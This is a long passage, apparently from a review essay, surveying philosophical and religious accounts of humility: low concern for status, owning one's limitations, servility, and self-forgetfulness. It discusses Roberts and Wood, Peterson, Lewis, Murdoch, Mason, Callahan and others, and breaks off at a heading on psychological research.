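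The aloof superior is less of a problem for Arpaly and Schroeder, because he does care about rank. Peterson makes this point about a man who says he doesn't care what anyone thinks because everyone else is a loser. The man may not want a high reputation, but he is sorting people into winners and losers, and he cares which he is. Peterson also doubts that coldness towards other people leads to indifference about rank. If I stopped caring about my neighbours' welfare, I would not find it any easier to accept that most of them were cleverer than I am.

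It is less clear whether someone is humble if he is so secure in his superiority that he never thinks about it. A duke who has never met anyone he had to defer to may give his rank little thought. Peterson's discussion of what she calls "democratic pride" suggests how to judge him. She describes a law student who tells herself that she only wants to finish in the middle of her class. The student still wants to come top but has got used to not doing so, and she would be distraught to find herself in the bottom half. Her desire for rank is latent, but she still has it. By the same reasoning, the duke is not humble if losing his title would devastate him for reasons unrelated to losing his house or his income.

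The same distinction resolves a case in *The Doxastic Account of Intellectual Humility* (Church 2016). Saul, a conceited medical student, is shipwrecked alone on a desert island. Church argues that on a low-concern theory Saul can't help being humble, because the island has no status for him to care about. But Saul can still want status when he can't get it, just as hungry sailors can want bread when they have none. If Saul would start competing with the crew of the first ship that rescued him, then he still cared about status on the island and only lacked opportunities to pursue it.

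In his essay for Big Questions Online, Roberts adds a condition that would directly exclude contempt. Following Paul and Jesus, he writes that we have the virtue of humility when love for other people or for God blocks our concern for status. Even if an aloof man has really lost his concern for status, love is not the reason. The condition is attractive, but anyone who adopts it concedes that indifference to rank is not enough for humility, because the source of the indifference also matters.

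### Professor P and his mistakes

*Intellectual Humility: Owning Our Limitations* (Whitcomb, Battaly, Baehr and Howard-Snyder, 2015) gives a counterexample that doesn't involve contempt. Professor P is an extremely talented philosopher who knows how talented he is. He is so obsessed with knowledge that he has no interest in status. He doesn't try to impress people or think he is entitled to special treatment. But when someone points out a mistake in his work, he tries to justify it, explain it away or cover it up, and he is notoriously bad at admitting that his arguments are weak.

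Professor P seems to satisfy even the full 2003 definition, in which love of knowledge crowds out concern for status. Whitcomb and colleagues conclude that low concern for status is not sufficient for intellectual humility. They think it isn't necessary either, because a woman in a male-dominated profession may need status to support her family and still be perfectly humble. Her case is no harder to explain with Roberts and Wood's later theory than that of the man who needs a good reputation to find work, but Professor P's case is harder.

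Whitcomb and colleagues propose that intellectual humility consists in being properly attentive to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. Attentive people notice a limitation when it matters. To own it, they must also accept that they have it, admit it to others when appropriate, care about it and try to do something about it. Whitcomb and colleagues illustrate noticing a limitation without owning it with an associate dean who knows that he is terrible at budgets but blames his staff or the recession when he overspends.

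A low-concern theorist should ask why Professor P covers up his mistakes, since hiding them from other people is odd behaviour in a man who doesn't care what they think of him. Perhaps he can't bear to think of himself as someone who gets things wrong. In that case he has the private kind of concern that Schueler saw in the misanthrope, and Roberts and Wood could say that he seeks self-importance in being right. Or he may be so devoted to his theory that he defends it with no thought of himself. Then he is stubborn and bad at philosophy, but it is less obvious that he is proud.

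Tanesini would say he lacks humility in either case. She divides intellectual humility into modesty about one's successes and acceptance of one's limitations, and argues that people can have one without much of the other. Some dogmatic people don't think they are special but cannot see that they might be wrong. Fanatics are the extreme case. They may dress and eat plainly and claim no credit, but they have lost the ability to admit an error. "Cocky" people, by contrast, boast about their abilities but take criticism remarkably well from anyone they regard as a peer.

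Tanesini nevertheless thinks Whitcomb and colleagues misdescribe the acceptance of limitations. They allow that someone could acquire the trait of humility for purely selfish reasons, although it would not then be a virtue. One of their examples is a greedy manager whose company rewards humility. He wants his employees to rate him as humble, so he trains himself to own his limitations. Tanesini replies that he would have no reason to admit a weakness serious enough to end his chances of promotion, but a humble person would admit it anyway. She concludes that the manager has a narrower disposition that only resembles humility. She says the same of a student who owns her limitations only to get better grades. If part of the grade depended on self-assessment, the student would give herself a higher mark than she deserved.

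This criticism helps the low-concern theorists more than Tanesini intends. The manager can't become humble because he cares too much about getting ahead, which suggests that people can reliably own their limitations only if they don't much mind losing rank by doing so. Tanesini herself says that a humble person isn't much concerned with pecking orders. She mainly objects that Roberts and Wood require humble people not to care about their successes. But Roberts and Wood accept a kind of pride in finished work that is very close to what she describes in her own view, where humble people value their successes for their intellectual worth and not for what they add to reputation or self-esteem.

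Peterson argues that people can own their limitations without being humble. She imagines a swimmer who always finishes in the middle at elite competitions. He knows exactly what is wrong with his technique, blames nobody else and works hard to correct it. But he also obsesses over his ranking and despises himself for being only a notch above the "losers". When he later breaks several world records, he looks down on everyone he has beaten. Whitcomb and colleagues could say that he was not responding to his limitations properly. Peterson replies that "owning" would then mean little more than responding virtuously, and the definition would no longer tell us what the virtue is. She adds that a person with no failings could be humble, as Christians believe Jesus was.

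Professor P shows that a person can be indifferent to reputation but bad at facing mistakes. Facing mistakes isn't enough for humility either, since the swimmer does so and is proud. One response is to require both indifference to reputation and the ability to face mistakes. In the Oxford thesis *What is Humility?*, Still amends the low-concern account so that humble people also attend to their flaws and recognise that everyone has equal moral worth. She admits that the amended account lacks unity, because it doesn't explain why these parts belong to a single trait.

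It may be better to keep a simple account of humility and say that Professor P lacks something else, such as open-mindedness or honesty. That is reasonable if he is only defending his theory. It is hard to believe if he routinely covers up his mistakes. The more we imagine him doing this to protect his self-image, the less he seems unconcerned with his own importance.

### People who do not value themselves

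In his 1973 essay "Servility and Self-Respect", the philosopher Thomas Hill described a woman he called the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband likes and invites the guests he wants to see. When his job takes him to another city, she moves without complaint because her friendships seem unimportant to her in comparison. She has few interests or ideals of her own. She agrees that women are as capable as men, but she believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family, and she is happy and proud to do it well. She doesn't compete with anyone or ask for special treatment. If humility is indifference to one's own rank, she looks very humble.

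Hill considered her servile because she fails to see that her own wishes have an equal claim. He did not object to the favours she does for her husband, which many people do for those they love. In a definition Peterson quotes, Hill says that what is wrong with servility is "a willingness to disavow one's moral status, publicly and systematically", without a strong reason. Another of Hill's examples, the Self-Deprecator, judges his own failings accurately and lets people mistreat him because he thinks he deserves it.

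Feminist writers have objected more generally to ideals of selflessness. The theologian Valerie Saiving argued in 1960 that theologians who treated pride as the basic sin and self-giving love as its cure had generalised from men's experience. She thought many women were more likely to have no self of their own than to put themselves first, because they spent their lives looking after other people. Advice to think less of their own importance would make that problem worse.

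A low-concern theorist can reply that Hill's characters are not indifferent to rank. The Self-Deprecator believes that a person's failings determine how others may treat him. He cares a great deal about rank and puts himself at the bottom. The Deferential Wife has accepted a ranking that puts her husband's wishes first. Someone indifferent to rank would not put up with bad treatment because of it.

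But the reply doesn't cover everyone. A severely depressed person may have no interest in being superior, in being admired, or in her own life. She isn't ranking herself low, and may not be thinking about rank at all. She satisfies Arpaly and Schroeder's definition, but few people would call her condition humility.

Roberts and Wood can say that she has lost interest in her importance as a person as well as in self-importance. The Deferential Wife is a less extreme case because she does take pride in something, but almost everything she does is part of somebody else's life.

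Lincoln shows how a person can have a secure sense of his own worth and still insist on very little. He tolerated McClellan's insolence, though he knew that a general owed him deference, and dismissed him in November 1862 when he judged that the army needed a different commander. The Deferential Wife might put up with the same rudeness because it would not occur to her that anyone owed her better. The two can look alike from outside for years, but they would act differently when something important depended on claiming what was theirs. People can decline to insist on a claim only if they believe they have one. Paul's letter to the Philippians, which an essay from the Biola University Center for Christian Thought discusses, describes Christ in a similar way, as not insisting on being equal to God.

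Church thinks that low-concern theorists also can't explain how anyone could be too humble. He regards intellectual humility as a mean between arrogance and servility. His example is Paul, an acclaimed dermatologist who cares nothing for status. Paul thinks that a patient's mole looks suspicious, but another man, Saul, insists, just to annoy Paul, that it is harmless. Paul is so uninterested in who outranks whom that he takes the objection seriously and treats Saul as an equal. Church suggests that this is too much humility, and it could harm the patient.

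Paul's mistake is about who knows more about moles, and caring about that is different from caring about status. A doctor with no vanity can still notice that his student is incompetent, and concern for the patient should make him notice. But the example counts somewhat against Arpaly and Schroeder, who expect people who don't care about their rank to often be ignorant of it. That ignorance is harmless when the ranking is about fame, but a person may need to know their rank when it depends on skill.

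Church also points out that researchers often measure humility simply as a lack of arrogance. They will count servile people as humble, and may conclude that humility makes people depressed. He thinks low-concern theorists can't object to such measures, because these theorists define humility only as the opposite of vices like arrogance. Roberts and Wood can object, as long as they treat servility as a lack of concern for importance as a person and not as a high degree of humility. A questionnaire based on their theory would need separate questions about the two kinds of importance.

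### Humility and disadvantage

Servility is more dangerous when powerful people have a reason to encourage it. *The Puzzle of Humility and Disparity* (Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues, 2021) quotes the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery. He recalled meeting enslaved Christians who believed God required them to wear their chains "with meekness and humility". The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois wrote that slavery had turned courtesy into humility and moral strength into submission. Slaveholders encouraged these traits because humble and docile people were easier to control.

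Whitcomb and colleagues distinguish the trait of humility from the virtue to explain how acting humbly can be a mistake, even if humility is a virtue and acting virtuously means acting well. Someone has the trait if they habitually attend to their limitations and own them, but they have the virtue only if they do so at the right times, towards the right people and for good reasons. An enslaved man who is always conscious of his limitations and defers to his owner has too much of the trait, an excess Whitcomb and colleagues call servility. They add that oppressors need humility far more than the people they oppress, who have more use for courage, perseverance and self-respect, though better laws may do more good than any of these virtues.

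Whitcomb and colleagues still think humility is useful to people who face injustice. Daryl Davis, a Black musician, has persuaded several members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave it by inviting them to meals and talking with them over a long period. He knows he can't change a Klansman's mind overnight, and compares the work to losing weight. Whitcomb and colleagues see this as owning a limitation, which lets him set goals he can reach. They also suggest that humility could protect oppressed people from believing they are inferior, because humble people are less likely to form beliefs that go beyond their evidence. This seems optimistic. Someone who has heard since childhood that she is inferior may think she has plenty of evidence for it, and a habit of attending to her limitations could easily give her more.

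Roberts and Wood's later theory gives a simpler answer to the Douglass case. His desire for freedom was not self-important, because he was not trying to rank above anyone. The slaveholders, however, sought importance by controlling other people, which is the vice of domination. When they told enslaved people to be humble, they were asking them to give up their importance as persons. On this theory, Douglass could reject that demand completely without becoming any less humble.

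The earlier version of the theory, by contrast, treats humility as an unusual lack of concern for status. If status includes other people's respect, an enslaved man who demands respect is to that extent less humble. He is also less humble on Schueler's definition if he wants people to acknowledge his achievements. Disadvantaged people often have good reason to want respect and acknowledgment, and they may not be able to separate these from rank. A woman who asks for the promotion that her male colleagues received is asking for both fair treatment and a higher position. On the later theory, she can be humble as long as she wants the position for its pay, work or fairness, and not to look down on anyone.

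Even a correct account of humility is easy to misuse, because an employer can accuse an underpaid worker of self-importance without proving it. Whitcomb and colleagues admit some unease about this, but they publish their arguments partly because they think humility, properly understood, supports forceful moral action.

### Humility in people with serious failings

Peterson's essay on Gary, a recovering alcoholic, is partly an answer to the suspicion that people of low standing who act humbly must be servile. Gary accepts a low place very publicly, by following a sponsor's instructions and making his apologies, including one to a man he had tried to kill at fifteen. But Hill's definition of servility makes an exception for people who have a strong reason to accept such a place, and Gary's fear of drinking again is one. Gary also doesn't think he has lost his basic dignity. He has no harsh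 words for the woman who called the police, and Peterson thinks taking offence would hardly be a sign of better emotional health.

Norvin Richards has a different doubt about such cases. He thinks we most admire humility in great people because they have to resist constant praise, whereas someone with obvious failings has little to be arrogant about. Peterson replies that Gary also had a strong temptation to resist, which was to pretend that his drinking was under control. He gave in for a long time, and was surprised when his psychiatrist called him an alcoholic after hearing him talk for five minutes. Peterson thinks Gary would still be a model of humility if he had kept relapsing, provided he went on admitting his faults and listening to people he used to despise. Gary's humility therefore isn't just modesty about getting sober.

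Some readers regard addiction as a disease and not a failing, so Peterson also gives the example of a woman who has spent years selling a pyramid scheme to her family and her poor neighbours while telling herself that she is empowering them. The scheme eventually bankrupts her too. If the woman then admits what she did and makes amends, Peterson would call her humble in the same way as Gary.

Peterson concludes that these cases support the definition in Roberts and Wood's 2007 book, with two changes. Their definition concerned social importance, meaning how other people rank someone. Peterson replaces this with comparative personal worth, meaning how someone really compares with others as a person. Humble people can still want to win a chess game or an Olympic medal, as long as they don't think winning would make them better people than the losers.

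Peterson's change resembles Roberts and Wood's move from status to self-importance. But they call the worth that proud people seek a false value, while she does not need to decide whether some people are worth more than others. She points out that someone can want to be the child of the rightful king of France even if there is no such king, and a proud person can likewise want to be a superior kind of person whether or not there are any. This makes her account easier to accept for someone like Aristotle, who thinks that people differ in worth, although he would still deny that indifference to the difference is a virtue.

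The second change limits humility to people who have a "model identity", a term Peterson takes from the philosopher James Kellenberger for a person's idea of the sort of person they ought to be. People feel pride when they live up to this ideal and shame when they fall far short. Two-year-olds generally don't care how they compare with others, but they have no model identity, so their indifference is not the virtue of humility. A humble woman whose ideal includes being intelligent will want to be intelligent, but not more intelligent than other people, and her own intelligence won't seem worth less to her when theirs improves.

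This second change improves the account by making explicit that a humble person must care about something in herself. It excludes a depressed woman who no longer has standards for her own life, and it explains why Gary's shame about his past is consistent with his humility. It does not exclude the Deferential Wife, whose model identity is to be a good servant to her family, and who may live up to it perfectly without ever comparing herself with another wife. To explain why she isn't humble, Peterson would still need Hill's point that people must recognise their own equal moral standing.

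The difference between Gary and the Deferential Wife also matters for how people use traditional advice about humility. Saint Benedict told his monks to truly believe that they were the lowest and vilest of men. Peterson defends such sayings as strong medicine for people who are too attached to their status, who often have to aim past a sensible middle point to reach it. She thinks people should give up what is due to them only when enough is at stake, as Gary's sobriety was. Benedict's instruction might have helped Gary during the years when he looked down on everyone else at his meetings, but it would have harmed the Deferential Wife, who would probably have agreed with it at once.

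## Self-forgetfulness: humility as where attention goes

Malcolm said that the idea of being eminent never seemed to have occurred to Moore, which describes what Moore thought about rather than what he wanted. What people want and what they think about usually match, because their minds drift towards whatever matters to them, but the two can differ. Some philosophers and many religious writers define humility by what people think about. In their view, humble people are self-forgetful, meaning that they habitually attend to things other than themselves and their merits.

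### Four interpreters

Suppose four equally good interpreters work at the same criminal court. Ruth doesn't care how she ranks among interpreters and rarely thinks about herself. Pavel badly wants to be the best in the city, but during his long working hours he thinks only about what the witness means. Clara has no interest in her rank, but she has listened anxiously to herself ever since she got a date wrong and a man spent a night in a cell because of it. Simon wants to be the best and listens to himself all day to hear how well he is doing.

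Ruth is humble and Simon is not under almost any theory. Roberts and Wood would also call Clara humble, because she seeks no self-importance, but not Pavel. If humility depended only on attention, Pavel would be humble and Clara would not.

Pavel hardly seems humble. If the court started giving the big trials to Simon, he would be miserable, and not because of the fees. His work keeps his ambition out of his mind without weakening it. Clara is more puzzling because she wants nothing for herself, but talking to her may be tiring, since the conversation keeps coming back to whether she made a mistake. She doesn't seem proud, yet she lacks something that Moore had.

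### Lewis and "thinking of yourself less"

The usual slogan for self-forgetfulness is "Humility is not thinking less of yourself; it is thinking of yourself less." People often credit it to the Christian writer C. S. Lewis, who never wrote it. Christianity Today's *Mere Misattribution?* (2024) traces it to the pastor Rick Warren's *The Purpose Driven Life*, and a near-identical version to a slightly earlier book by Rick Howard and Jamie Lash. Howard and Lash gave their version just before quoting Lewis, which may be why he gets the credit. But the line is older than both books. In Selling Power's interview *The Simple Eloquence of One Minute Management*, the management writer Ken Blanchard says a version appears in *The Power of Ethical Management* (1988), which he wrote with the preacher Norman Vincent Peale.

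What Lewis actually wrote in *Mere Christianity* (1952) is more demanding. He predicts that a really humble man will seem cheerful and interested in what you say, and adds that "he will not be thinking about himself at all". But Lewis doesn't define humility by attention alone, and he would not have called Pavel humble. He thinks pride is competitive by nature, so that proud people enjoy being richer or cleverer than others, not simply being rich or clever.

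Lewis also explains how attention can go wrong even when the desire is innocent. A child whose teacher praises her for a lesson is right to be glad that she pleased him. The trouble starts when her attention shifts from the teacher to herself, and she begins to think what a fine person she must be. So we can't tell whether people are humble just from whether they enjoy praise.

In Lewis's novel *The Screwtape Letters*, the senior devil Screwtape complains in a letter to a junior devil about what God wants from talented people. According to LitCharts' study guide to the novel, God wants a man to be able to build the best cathedral in the world, know that it is beautiful, and be no happier about it than if someone else had built it. Lewis's architect can be humble without underestimating his work, but he can't take the special pleasure in having done a good thing himself that Roberts and Wood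 allow. Lewis's standard seems too strict. An architect who has spent twenty years on a cathedral may love it more than other cathedrals without thinking that it makes him better than other architects.

The American pastor Timothy Keller's short book *The Freedom of Self-Forgetfulness* (2012) began as a sermon. It discusses a passage in which Paul tells the Corinthians that he cares very little how they judge him and does not even judge himself. Keller points out that we don't notice our toes unless something is wrong with them, and thinks something is also wrong with an ego that constantly draws our attention. His remedy is for Christians to believe that God has already accepted them, so that they can stop judging themselves. For Keller, then, people first stop being concerned with proving their worth, and self-forgetfulness follows.

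### Weil, Murdoch and Buddhist equanimity

Simone Weil (1909–1943), a French philosopher, thought of attention as a way of waiting, in which one keeps one's mind open and lets the object come to it. In an essay on school studies, she observed that pupils who are told to pay attention frown, hold their breath and tense their muscles, and two minutes later cannot say what they were attending to. She thought a geometry problem could train real attention even if the pupil never solved it, and that the same ability would later allow the pupil to attend to someone who was suffering.

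The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch took the idea from Weil. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she describes looking out of a window while brooding over some damage to her prestige, and suddenly noticing a hovering kestrel. For a moment she thinks of nothing else, and when she returns to what was bothering her, it seems less important. Murdoch thought that anxious fantasies about ourselves stop us from seeing other people properly. She wrote that in a rare humble person one is amazed by "the absence of the anxious avaricious tentacles of the self". *Humility and Ethical Development* (Mason, 2020) uses this passage as a starting point.

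Murdoch gives attention a moral purpose that the slogan lacks. She thinks we should think about ourselves less because other people are real and we keep getting them wrong. She also wrote that the humble man "sees himself as nothing", which is poor advice for the Deferential Wife. Milligan's *Murdochian humility* (2007) keeps most of her view but removes the self-abnegation and allows a limited kind of pride.

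Buddhist writers recommend equanimity, which sounds similar but works differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a kind of indifference to other people's approval and resentment. Buddhist thinkers use it to counter pride or conceit (*māna*) and the attachment to self that they believe causes suffering. Early Buddhist texts count "I am better", "I am equal" and "I am worse" as three forms of the same conceit. A monk who ranks himself lowest in the monastery is still ranking himself, which is close to Peterson's point that humble people must give up the aversion to being inferior.

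But Buddhist teachers generally have meditators watch their own thoughts and feelings closely, including conceit, to see that these come and go and are not a lasting self. These meditators are rather like Clara without the anxiety. The thirteenth-century Zen teacher Dōgen wrote that "to study the self is to forget the self". This tradition therefore supports the view that humility is about concern, because it allows people to observe themselves a great deal as long as they don't cling to what they see. It also answers the case of the depressed woman who has lost interest in everything. In the fifth century, Buddhaghosa warned that indifference that comes from failing to notice or understand can be mistaken for equanimity.

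### Modesty as inattention to one's merits

Nicolas Bommarito gave the most precise version of the attention theory in 2013. He uses "modesty" and "humility" interchangeably. As Mason sets out his account, a modest person must meet three conditions:

1. They have a good quality to be modest about.
2. They direct their conscious attention away from the quality or its value, or towards the outside causes that helped to produce it.
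3. They do so because of morally good desires or values, or because they lack certain bad ones.

Bommarito doesn't require people to forget their merits completely. A chemist who has won a prize can think about it when she writes her speech, as long as she doesn't dwell on how good she is. She may find herself thinking about the teacher who lent her his laboratory keys. Bommarito also thinks modesty can be an inner virtue that never shows in behaviour, so the chemist might be modest even if she were alone on a research ship.

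Clara meets Bommarito's conditions more easily than Lewis's. She thinks about herself constantly, but about her mistakes, not her merits. Pavel's case depends on how we read the third condition. He keeps his mind off his merits because he loves the work, which is a good desire, but he still has the bad desire to be above other interpreters.

Mason objects to all three conditions. Like Ben-Ze'ev, she denies that humility requires a good quality, since people can apologise humbly for their failures. She also sees no reason to treat attention as more basic than the other signs of humility, such as enjoying other people's successes or being patient with their shortcomings. Bommarito suggests that attention explains these, since people can only enjoy a success they notice. Mason replies that people also notice what already matters to them.

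Mason's most serious objection is to the third condition, because Bommarito does not specify which good desires count. She imagines someone who listens carefully to skilful poetry readings in order to describe them to a friend who loves poetry. This listener attends to other people's talents for a good reason, but the habit shows friendship, not humility. Mason argues that if we have to know which desire is behind the attention before we can call it humble, then what matters is the desire, and the attention is a symptom of the desire.

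Pavel's case supports her. We hesitate to call him humble because of what he wants, even though his attention is where it should be.

Mason's own view is that humble people do not "valorize" being superior to others, meaning they don't care about it for its own sake. To be humble about running, for example, a person must care about running but not about being better at it than other people. Someone who comes last in a race may be disappointed because she came last, or because the result shows she could run better. Only the first kind of disappointment counts against her humility. Like Peterson, Mason thinks a humble chess player can still want to win.

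Mason's main example is Gwendolen in George Eliot's novel *Daniel Deronda*. Gwendolen is proud of her singing, but after a great musician tells her she has no special talent, she can no longer enjoy music at all. Daniel, who knows his own music isn't good for much, says hearing people do something finely makes him want to try. Mason concludes that Gwendolen cared about her musical rank at the expense of music. She thinks rankings also make us worse judges of the things we rank. For example, we can't judge who dances better by counting a ballet dancer's pirouettes and measuring the height of her jumps.

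This is very close to Roberts and Wood's view, as Mason notes. She takes from Murdoch an explanation of what humility does for people. Murdoch thought the humble man was perhaps the most likely to become good. Mason defends a weaker claim, that humility removes obstacles to becoming better. People who don't need to be superior find it easier to admit a failing, listen to advice and copy someone who does better. Gwendolen can't do these things, because each would mean admitting that somebody is ahead of her.

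Mason's account has trouble with self-absorbed people who never compare themselves with anyone. She likens a person who cares only about his own achievements to small children, who are proud of their scribbles and unmoved by great art. She concludes that he is neither humble nor lacking in humility, because his fault is of another kind. But a retired man might talk all evening about his roses and never ask his guests a question. He doesn't think his roses are better than theirs, and it hasn't occurred to him that they might have any. Most of his guests would say he needs more humility. A theory based on self-forgetfulness explains why, and this seems to me the best argument for keeping attention in an account of humility.

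### Freedom from prideful distraction

Cardiff University's *A Careful Call for Humility* (2025), an essay for general readers, defines humility as "freedom from prideful distraction by the ego". The essay is almost certainly by Laura Frances Callahan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, since it presents the phrase as coming from its author's academic work and Callahan gave this account of humility in *Humility for Everyone* (published online in 2021). She later extended the account to intellectual humility.

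Callahan (2024), in *Intellectual humility and Christian faith*, compares this account with Roberts and Wood's low-concern account. On her account, intellectually humble people can think about a question without their egos getting in the way. Callahan (2025), in *Stubborn Fools and the Arrogantly Open-minded*, gives the example of a person who can't follow a philosophy talk because he is busy preparing a brilliant question to ask in front of an important audience. Another person can't judge an argument fairly because she keeps wondering whether it will make her look foolish. Callahan adds that such distractions can be unconscious, so people can't always tell they are distracted.

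The account explains some kinds of arrogance that don't involve refusing to change one's mind. Callahan's character Sam grew up accepting fluoride in drinking water without thinking about it, then decided that it was a government hoax. She was quick to revise her belief, which psychologists' questionnaires usually treat as a sign of intellectual humility. But the new belief attracted her partly because it let her feel that she had seen through something. Another character, Jim, insists that black must come up next on the roulette wheel and won't listen to an explanation of why he is wrong, but he may be humble and just confused or drunk.

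Callahan can also explain when humble people should think about their status. The Cardiff essay points out that Frederick Douglass's concern for his status was part of his work to end slavery rather than a distraction from it.

The difficulty is in the word "prideful". Callahan gives the example of a writer so distracted by pride that she can hardly write, because she keeps checking whether she is writing well. Clara checks herself in much the same way, but because she is worried about the defendants. To decide whether her distraction is prideful, we have to ask what she cares about, so the account can't replace concern with attention. The account also seems to count Pavel as humble, even though he cares a great deal about being the best, as long as this doesn't disturb his thinking. Callahan could reply that humility requires freedom from distraction in general, not just on good days, and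 that Pavel would probably be distracted if a rival began to overtake him.

The theories divide over the four interpreters roughly as follows:

| Account | Ruth: doesn't care, rarely thinks of herself | Pavel: cares, absorbed in work | Clara: doesn't care, monitors herself | Simon: cares, monitors himself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and Wood | Humble | Not humble | Humble | Not humble |
| Lewis | Humble | Not humble | Not fully humble | Not humble |
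| Bommarito | Humble | Humble only if love of the work is enough | Humble | Not humble |
| Mason | Humble | Not humble | Humble | Not humble |
| Callahan | Humble | Humble if his ambition never distracts him | Humble if her worry is only for the defendants | Not humble |

### Dunnington's radical humility

Kent Dunnington, a philosopher at Biola University, thinks most modern accounts of humility aren't demanding enough. In the university's *Introduction to Humility*, he writes that humility is mainly about how people care about their strengths and weaknesses, and less about judging them accurately. Roberts and Wood share this view, but Dunnington goes further in his book *Humility, Pride, and Christian Virtue Theory* (2019), drawing on Augustine and the early monks. He argues that modern philosophers made humility less demanding by pairing it with a proper pride that protects self-esteem,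 while the humility he describes leaves no room for any pride.

On Dunnington's account, perfectly humble people do not care about forming, living up to or defending an "ego ideal", a picture of the self from which a person draws a sense of worth. They can do without one because they trust God to take complete care of their well-being. Even Roberts and Wood's absence account allows people to care about their importance as persons, but Dunnington asks them to give that up too. Sydney Carton could still go to the guillotine, but out of love for the people he was saving and not to amount to something.

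This contradicts Peterson, who thinks people can't have the virtue of humility without an idea of the sort of person they ought to be. Dunnington's view handles the Deferential Wife better than Peterson's does. The wife's sense of worth depends on an ego ideal, so she isn't humble in Dunnington's sense. The depressed woman has no such ideal, but she isn't humble either, because she doesn't trust anyone to take care of her.

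The account depends on God to secure our well-being. Without that security, a person who stops protecting her sense of worth may be left without one. Dunnington accepts that his view makes little sense apart from Christian doctrine and regards this as a strength. But an atheist then has no reason to adopt it, and a believer whose faith is shaky might be unwise to.

### Trying to forget oneself

Suppose Simon decides to become more like Ruth. During the next hearing he keeps checking whether he is thinking about himself, and each check is a thought about himself. If he finds that he has gone ten minutes without one, he is pleased with himself, which makes him think about himself even more.

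In a passage reprinted in Bible Gateway's *C. S. Lewis Daily* (2024), Lewis's Screwtape tells a junior devil to make his human victim notice that he is being humble, so that he becomes proud of it. If the man tries to suppress this pride, the devil should make him proud of trying, and so on for as many rounds as the devil likes. But Screwtape warns against keeping it up for too long, because the man may laugh at it and go to bed.

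Simon has one problem with the method and another with the motive. The method is a problem because avoiding a thought seems to require looking out for it. In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students to think aloud for five minutes without thinking of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they did. On average, the students thought of one more than once a minute. Thoughts about oneself are probably harder to avoid, since a person's own name, voice and plans come up all day.

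The motive is a problem because Simon may want to be humble out of pride. The philosopher Robinson, developing an argument he made with Mark Alfano, calls the resulting difficulty the inculcation paradox. People can become generous through practice, such as giving money away until it comes easily. But someone who seeks out praise to practise declining it has already failed to be humble. Robinson thinks deliberately holding back a boast is no better, because it is only false modesty.

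The second example is less convincing than the first. A woman who holds back a boast because she wants to be admired for her modesty is falsely modest, but a woman who holds it back because she has noticed that her boasts hurt her brother isn't pretending. She still has to master the urge, so she has continence and not yet humility. Robinson's argument shows that such practice isn't itself humble, but it leaves open whether such practice can lead to humility.

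Many writers answer the paradox by saying that humility is a by-product of attending to something else. The philosopher Jon Elster pointed out in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that some states are by-products of this kind, which people can rarely bring about by aiming at them directly. Nobody can fall asleep by concentrating on it, for example, but people can turn out the light and put the phone in another room. Similarly, Simon could stop checking himself and spend his evenings reading the case files, hoping that the cases will come to interest him more than his performance does.

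Screwtape seems to fear self-forgetfulness too. In the letter that The Washington Times (2016) reprints, he tries to rid people of any strong personal taste, even for county cricket, stamps or cocoa, if they enjoy the thing "without caring twopence what other people say about it". He says such pleasures aren't virtues, but he distrusts their innocence and self-forgetfulness. The devils would rather people gave up the books and food they really like for the "best" ones.

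Absorption can leave pride untouched, which is a problem for the by-product reply. Pavel forgets himself all day but wants to be the best as much as ever. Roberts's geneticist who loves both the research and the fame has the same problem. Seeing the kestrel had a more lasting effect on Murdoch, because her injured prestige still seemed less important when she thought about it again. But a single change of mood is not much evidence that her character had changed. It also matters what people attend to. A man who spends his weekends absorbed in his chess club's rankings is not likely to become humble that way, however completely he forgets himself.

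Crossway's *C. S. Lewis and the Beauty of Self-Forgetfulness* argues that admiring created things always eventually turns back into pride, and that only the love of God can keep people humble. "Always" is too strong, since Barbara McClintock seems to have loved genetics for decades without becoming self-important. Religious people can be proud too. In *Mere Christianity*, Lewis describes believers who admit that they are nothing before God while imagining that God much prefers them to ordinary people.

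The by-product reply is most convincing when it describes a change in what people love as well as in what they notice. Peterson's Gary went to his meetings to save himself from drinking, not to become humble, but his motive hardly matters because he came to care about other things. The same could happen to Simon if he takes up the case files to improve his character and then finds he wants to know what happened to the defendant.

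### Noticing one's own faults

If humble people never thought about themselves, they could not notice their faults, let alone own them as Whitcomb and colleagues require. Even Lewis's account needs some self-attention, because a person must think about himself to take what Lewis calls the first step towards humility, realising that he is proud. Lewis says that nothing can happen before that step.

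The simplest reply is that self-forgetfulness is a habit with exceptions. A driver should watch the road, but has to glance at the fuel gauge now and then. Callahan can say the same, because on her account thinking about oneself is a fault only when it comes from pride and distracts from what matters. But someone has to judge when the exceptions apply, and self-absorbed people are bad at this. Simon, for example, could easily convince himself that every minute spent listening to his own voice makes him a better interpreter.

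Weil gives more useful advice. She tells pupils to look slowly and carefully at each exercise they have done badly, without making excuses, and to trace every mistake to its source. She thinks this can teach them humility, which she values above any progress in their studies. The pupil learns something about herself while her attention is on the exercise. This would probably help Clara more than telling her to stop worrying. She could check the transcript after each hearing, correct what was wrong and go home. At present she spends the hearing listening to herself, and may well miss what the witness says.

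Murdoch gives an example of someone who does need to look at herself directly. A mother-in-law thinks her son has married a silly, vulgar girl. She behaves perfectly towards the girl, but one day she tells herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Over time she comes to see the girl as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar. She could not have corrected her view without that moment of self-criticism. But if she had gone on examining her own jealousy, she might have learned a lot about it without learning anything about her daughter-in-law.

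People who rarely think about themselves can also learn about their faults from others. The man with the roses could find out that he was boring his guests by looking at their faces, without examining his character, but he doesn't look. Learning this way is harder for a mathematician so absorbed in a proof that she forgets her daughter's birthday, because she is thinking about neither herself nor her daughter. Murdoch and Weil would say that attention to mathematics can't replace the attention to people that she lacks. She may have no pride and still need somebody to point out what she has done.

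## Hypo-egoic humility and the psychological evidence

Philosophers and religious writers who praise self-forgetfulness mostly argue from invented characters and people they admire. Psychologists have tried to find out whether ordinary humble people think less about themselves, or whether something else sets them apart. Mark Leary, who doubts that the desire for status is a fundamental motive, began studying humility because he was interested in the harm that self-preoccupation does. In *The Curse of the Self* (2004), he argued that the ability to think about ourselves lets us plan and learn, but also makes us brood over insults and defend flattering opinions of ourselves.

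### From hypo-egoic states to nonentitlement

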